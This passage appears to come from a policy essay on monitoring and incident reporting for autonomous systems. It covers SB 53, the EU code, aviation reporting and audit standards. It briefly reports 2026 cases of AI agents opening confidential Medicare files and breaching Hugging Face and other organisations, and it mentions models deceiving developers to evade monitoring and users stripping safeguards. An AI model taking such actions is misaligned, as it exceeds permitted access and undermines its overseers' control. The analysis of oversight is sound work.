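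Some developers also let anyone download their models. A customer that runs a copy on its own computers holds all the records, and the developer receives none unless the customer sends them. The customer may also have retrained the model or removed its safeguards. The manufacturer of an offline household robot at least knows the robot's design, but a developer may not know how many copies of its model exist or how people have changed them.

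Most public evidence on how well developers monitor their models concerns what they have promised to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, which matters because a company that monitors only for known risks will miss others.

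The criteria include pairs of indicators that resemble the safety performance indicators used for cars. The first measures how dangerous a model might be, and if it crosses a threshold, the second must show that the safeguards are strong enough. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies instead used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A low score doesn't prove that a company monitors badly, since it may do more or less than it has promised in writing.

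### When developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers:

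- theft of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

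Only the last of these clearly covers a violation that has harmed nobody. An incident in which an agent reads confidential files without permission would usually not be on the list. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

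The EU has broader rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, separately from the duties in Articles 72 and 73 for high-risk systems. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for a first report within 2 days of the developer becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

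Under the code, developers should also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and make it easy for customers and others to report them. This resembles the active part of the German duty to observe products. Such searches and reports could reveal violations by copies of a model that the developer can't monitor directly, if somebody outside the company has noticed the violations.

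### How long did detection take in 2026?

Three cases from 2026 give some idea of how long after an agent's violation its developer learned of it or told the public.

| Case | When it happened | What is known about detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people | June 18 | OpenAI learned of it in August | About 6 to 11 weeks |
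| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | July 11–13 | OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were the likely cause | 7 to 9 days |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30 | 3 to 4 months from the earliest breach to disclosure |

The last figure is not comparable with the others because Anthropic may have detected the breaches some time before disclosing them. The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened during tests of the models' abilities, not while customers were using the models.

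Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. As with Austin's school buses, an outsider had evidence of the event before the manufacturer is known to have recognised it. Establishing the cause took both Hugging Face's evidence of the break-in and OpenAI's records of what its agents had done.

The two test cases don't show whether violations in customer use take more or less time to find than violations in tests. A developer may find violations sooner in its own tests because it has no customer's privacy to protect and can save every action. But companies may also watch their tests less closely because they assume that the agents can't reach anything outside.

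The reporting deadlines would have done little to shorten these delays. If the EU code's five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face breach, the five days would have started on July 20, a week after the attack ended. For the Medicare files, any deadline that runs from discovery would have started in August, however long the agent's actions had been in OpenAI's records.

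## Who should check the manufacturer's monitoring?

Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers a violation, so a company can avoid them by not looking for violations. Where the law requires a company to look, the authorities mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how well it did so.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

When a company finds a violation, it creates a record that can be used against it. The record can start a reporting deadline, lead to a recall, show a regulator that the company knew of a defect, and help an injured person win a claim. A company that doesn't look avoids these consequences unless someone else finds the problem.

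Suppose a robotaxi company suspects a dangerous fault in its software. For £0.5 million it could search its recordings and be sure of finding the fault, which would then cost £2 million to report and fix, for a total of £2.5 million. If it doesn't search and outsiders find the fault, it pays the same £2 million plus £10 million in fines, damages and lost business. If the probability that outsiders find it is q, not searching costs £12 million × q on average. The company therefore saves money on average by not searching if q is below 2.5/12, or about 21%.

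A regulator can change this result by making outsiders more likely to find the fault, by raising the penalty for faults the company should have found, or by making it cheaper for the company to admit a fault. If the regulator relies on penalties alone, they may have to be very large. If outsiders had only a 10% chance of finding the fault, the extra cost would have to rise from £10 million to £23 million before searching paid off.

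The example leaves out several reasons for a manufacturer to look for violations. Recordings of violations help engineers improve the software, and a fault that injures people costs more the longer it stays in the fleet. In some countries a court may hold the company liable for failing to look. Insurers could charge less for a fleet whose driving they can examine, and the Department for Transport's call for evidence *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) notes their interest in using vehicle data to set prices. Damage to a company's reputation may hurt it more than any fine, as it did Cruise, but mainly if outsiders are likely to learn what happened.

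Nobody appears to have measured which incentives prevail among makers of autonomous machines. Zoox searched for lane crossings without known public pressure, but a company that chose not to search would leave no comparable record.

Better evidence comes from pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed, so both threats and protection seem to encourage disclosure. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed were minor compared with those the agency found itself, so a company that admits small problems may still avoid looking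 for large ones.

### How aviation encourages reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish them, has run the programme since 1976. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA may not use them for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

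Airlines also analyse routine flight data. An aircraft records its speed, height, control settings and many other values, which the airline downloads after the flight. Software flags events such as a steep descent close to the ground, and analysts look for trends across the fleet. At many US airlines only a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying.

American and European rules protect these sources in different ways:

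- In the United States, flight data programmes are voluntary. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA does not use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. It can withdraw approval if the airline fails to correct problems that the data reveal.
- In the EU, airlines must analyse flight data from aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes, under a programme that does not punish crews. Lighter aeroplanes are exempt.
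- A separate EU regulation of 2014 requires aviation staff, including those at manufacturers, to report listed occurrences within 72 hours. Like the British scheme mentioned earlier, it generally protects people who report inadvertent breaches from legal proceedings, and it also stops employers from penalising them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

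Evidence from Denmark suggests that such protection increases reporting. In 2001 Denmark required aviation staff to report incidents and promised confidentiality and immunity to those who reported in time. Its air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Because the duty and the protection began together, it is unclear how much each contributed, and the increase in reports doesn't show that flying became safer.

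The protection also depends on continuing trust. By the end of 2008, programmes in which pilots reported to their airlines had lapsed at several US carriers, including American and Delta, after unions and managers disagreed about discipline.

### Does the comparison hold for self-driving cars?

Airlines, rather than aircraft manufacturers, hold much of the routine flight data. An airline that finds a badly flown approach can retrain its pilots, and the finding usually doesn't threaten its whole fleet. A robotaxi company that finds a violation may have to recall its own software from every car, so it risks more by looking for violations.

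Aircraft manufacturers have not always been open about what they find. In 2017 Boeing learned that a cockpit alert did not work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft. It judged that the fault did not affect safety, and told the FAA and airlines about it only after the first of two fatal crashes, in October 2018. Aviation's protections for pilots did not prevent this delay.

Flight crews can also report things that no recorder captures, such as a confusing instruction from air traffic control. A driverless robotaxi has no crew, and the closest equivalents are remote assistance staff, recording reviewers, mechanics and cleaners. They see only part of what happens on the road, but they may know that a trigger is broken or that a manager closes events too quickly. A confidential channel to an outside body, like the one NASA runs for pilots, would let them report such problems.

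The argument for protecting individuals therefore applies to robotaxis, but the argument for protecting companies is weaker. A pilot may keep quiet for fear of losing a licence, but this concern doesn't apply to software. If the company were also immune, nobody would be penalised for the violation. It seems reasonable to protect employees who report in good faith, and to reduce a company's penalties only for violations that it found itself, reported promptly and fixed. If this cut the cost of a self-reported fault in the earlier example from £2 million to £1 million, searching would be worthwhile for the company if outsiders had at least a 12.5% chance of finding the fault, rather than at least 21%.

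Britain plans to separate safety investigations from enforcement. Its new statutory inspectors, like the existing investigators of air, rail and marine accidents, will look for causes without assigning blame, and will make non-binding recommendations. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes. An in-use regulator will handle sanctions, and the Department for Transport intends to set up a firewall so that the regulator can't obtain the inspectors' evidence. The regulator can still demand the same recordings from the company, so the firewall will probably protect what people tell inspectors better than it protects the recordings.

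Robotaxi companies also need a way to warn one another, just as United and TWA needed one. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) told the Department for Transport that companies should share safety-critical lessons promptly instead of waiting for periodic government reports. The department's *automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leaves this sharing out of the ten principles, on the grounds that ministers can require it as a condition of authorisation.

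### What would each outside check catch?

| Outside check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the monitoring system | Alerts that nobody reviews, broken triggers, conveniently chosen thresholds | Violations that the cars never recorded |
| Regulator access to raw data | Recorded violations that the company overlooked, misjudged or left out of its reports | Unrecorded violations, and most recorded ones if few people are searching |
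| Public incident data | Patterns across companies, and safety claims that the figures contradict | Violations that the company did not find or report |
| Independent investigators | Why a violation happened and why the company's monitor missed it | Most events, because each investigation takes so long |
| Reports from police, schools and the public | Violations that the car failed to perceive | Anything without a witness or an outside camera |
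| Periodic vehicle inspection | A worn sensor or outdated software on a particular car | A software fault that every car shares |

An audit is of little use if the auditor depends on the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers changed this for a random group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. A transport regulator should therefore probably choose the auditors of a robotaxi company's monitoring, even if the company pays for them.

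The British in-use regulator will have strong powers to obtain data. It will be able to require a company to supply information or send someone for interview, and to search the premises under a warrant. Examining everything it could obtain will be much harder. The fleet of 3,000 cars in earlier examples drives 45,000 hours a day, and twenty reviewers who each watched six hours of video a day would see less than 0.3% of that. Raw data is therefore better for following up a complaint or testing a company's claims than for a general search.

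The regulator needs few resources to collect reports from outside the company, and the company can't choose which violations they reveal. The Department for Transport expects the regulator to consider information from the police and highway authorities, as well as camera data and complaints from the public. For each report, the regulator can ask when the company first flagged the event. If police and schools report 20 violations and the company had flagged only four beforehand, its monitoring needs attention.

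The Motorcycle Industry Association (MCIA) warned the Department for Transport that some cars may not record a glancing blow from the side that knocks a rider off a motorcycle, because their systems detect collisions from a sudden change in acceleration. MCIA wants the government to refuse authorisation to any system that relies only on hard deceleration to detect crashes. Until such systems improve, the rider's complaint might be the only evidence of this kind of collision.

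### What manufacturers, regulators and safety groups want

In 2025 the British government asked for views on its safety principles and received 80 responses. Seven came from developers or manufacturers of vehicle technology, 11 from safety and road-user groups, and none from universities or disability groups, according to the Department for Transport. The department's summary shows what arguments people made, but not how common each view is among the public.

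Industry respondents generally wanted Britain to rely on the monitoring reports and data storage that the new UN rules require. A company that operates in 20 countries might otherwise have to count the same events in 20 different ways, which would cost money without making its cars safer. techUK's *Call for Evidence* (2026), the technology trade association's response to a later consultation, makes a similar argument for aligning British vehicle approval with the UN rules.

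Some industry respondents also opposed publishing measures such as near misses, which they considered neither useful nor practical for judging a driving system. A couple asked for company data to be aggregated and anonymised, because figures from different systems and places could mislead people who lacked the context. A detailed account of a near miss could also reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as which objects the software has trouble recognising.

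Raw counts of violations can mislead when companies detect different shares of them. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance on similar roads. Company A finds 90 of the 100 violations its cars commit, and Company B finds 40 of 200. If both publish what they found, A appears to have more than twice as many violations as B, although it has half as many.

This is a good reason to publish more information rather than none. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), lists miles driven alongside incidents among the data the Act would require. The briefing also calls for measurements that different companies can repeat and reproduce. ITS UK (2025), a transport technology body, recommends reporting fleet-wide indicators by time, place and software version, and deciding in advance which trends would make a regulator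 intervene. If an independently checked detection rate were published too, readers could correct the comparison between A and B. Companies could still give the technical details to the regulator in confidence.

Regulators depend on manufacturers for data and expertise. The Department for Transport asks what specialist knowledge its investigators will need, and says proprietary software and encryption keys could be obstacles. It also asks how a company might determine whether its vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. The department intends to work with companies and try informal advice before it uses sanctions. This is sensible for a regulator with a small staff, because companies can do the expensive work of searching for violations while officials check a sample. But a regulator that needs a company's goodwill to understand the data may hesitate to punish the company.

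Safety groups are less willing to rely on companies' goodwill. The Department for Transport reports that several respondents thought companies might deliberately leave minor incidents out of their reports, and that some wanted the data independently verified. RoSPA asked the department to make near-miss reporting mandatory and to require each operator of driverless vehicles to have a dedicated safety monitoring team. It also wants monitoring to include the views of pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders, who may start avoiding a road because the cars frighten them, which the cars would not record. MCIA wants independent annual audits and regular publication of near misses that involve vulnerable road users.

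IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023) calls for independent proof that vehicles keep complying throughout their lives. The two associations represent testing and inspection organisations, which would presumably get much of the extra work. They are still right that sensors degrade and software changes after approval, but this supports inspecting individual cars more than any particular check on fleet monitoring.

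The industry has a strong case against duplication when a country demands the same facts in a new format. Its case against independent checking is weaker, because an auditor can use data the company already collects. Mandatory near-miss reporting is harder to judge, since respondents asked the government to define a near miss. Without a definition, a cautious company would report thousands of harmless events, while a less cautious one would report almost none.

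### What would count as reasonable monitoring?

An auditor needs a standard, and words such as "proportionate" leave a lot of room for disagreement. The standard could scale the monitoring effort to the harm and the size of the fleet, as in the negligence rule that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a better monitor costs £1 million a year and prevents harm worth £100 per car per year. It would be worth buying only for a fleet of more than 10,000 cars.

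This standard avoids imposing a large company's costs on a small one. However, new designs usually start in small fleets, when their faults are least understood, and even a fleet of 50 cars can kill someone. A regulator could address this by setting a minimum standard for violations that could kill, regardless of fleet size. Another problem is that the company would supply most of the figures for expected harm.

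Alternatively, the regulator could require a measured detection rate, for example 90% for illegally passing a school bus. An auditor could plant 29 independent test cases and accept the monitor if it found all of them. A monitor with a true rate below 90% would have less than a 5% chance of passing (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Demonstrating a 99% rate the same way would take 299 cases. The cases would have to be secret and realistic, and some would have to take place on a test track, because edited recordings can't show whether a car would have saved the event. The auditor should count only the violations that staff confirm, because otherwise a company could pass by flagging everything.

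A third standard would set a deadline that runs from the violation itself. If a company had seven days to discover that its car had passed a stopped school bus, it could no longer delay the deadline by not reviewing the recording. But the average time to discovery would be a poor measure, because it excludes violations that the company never discovers. A company that found half of its violations within a day and missed the rest would still have an average of a day or less.

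A better rule would combine the last two standards and require companies to find, for example, 90% of one kind of dangerous violation within seven days. The regulator would test the percentage with planted cases and use reports from police and schools to check whether the company had also flagged real events in time. It could begin with violations that can be defined clearly in software, such as passing stopped school buses and running red lights. Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a violation of a principle such as predictable behaviour, so a detection rate would mean little there, and the regulator would probably have to judge the company's effort instead.
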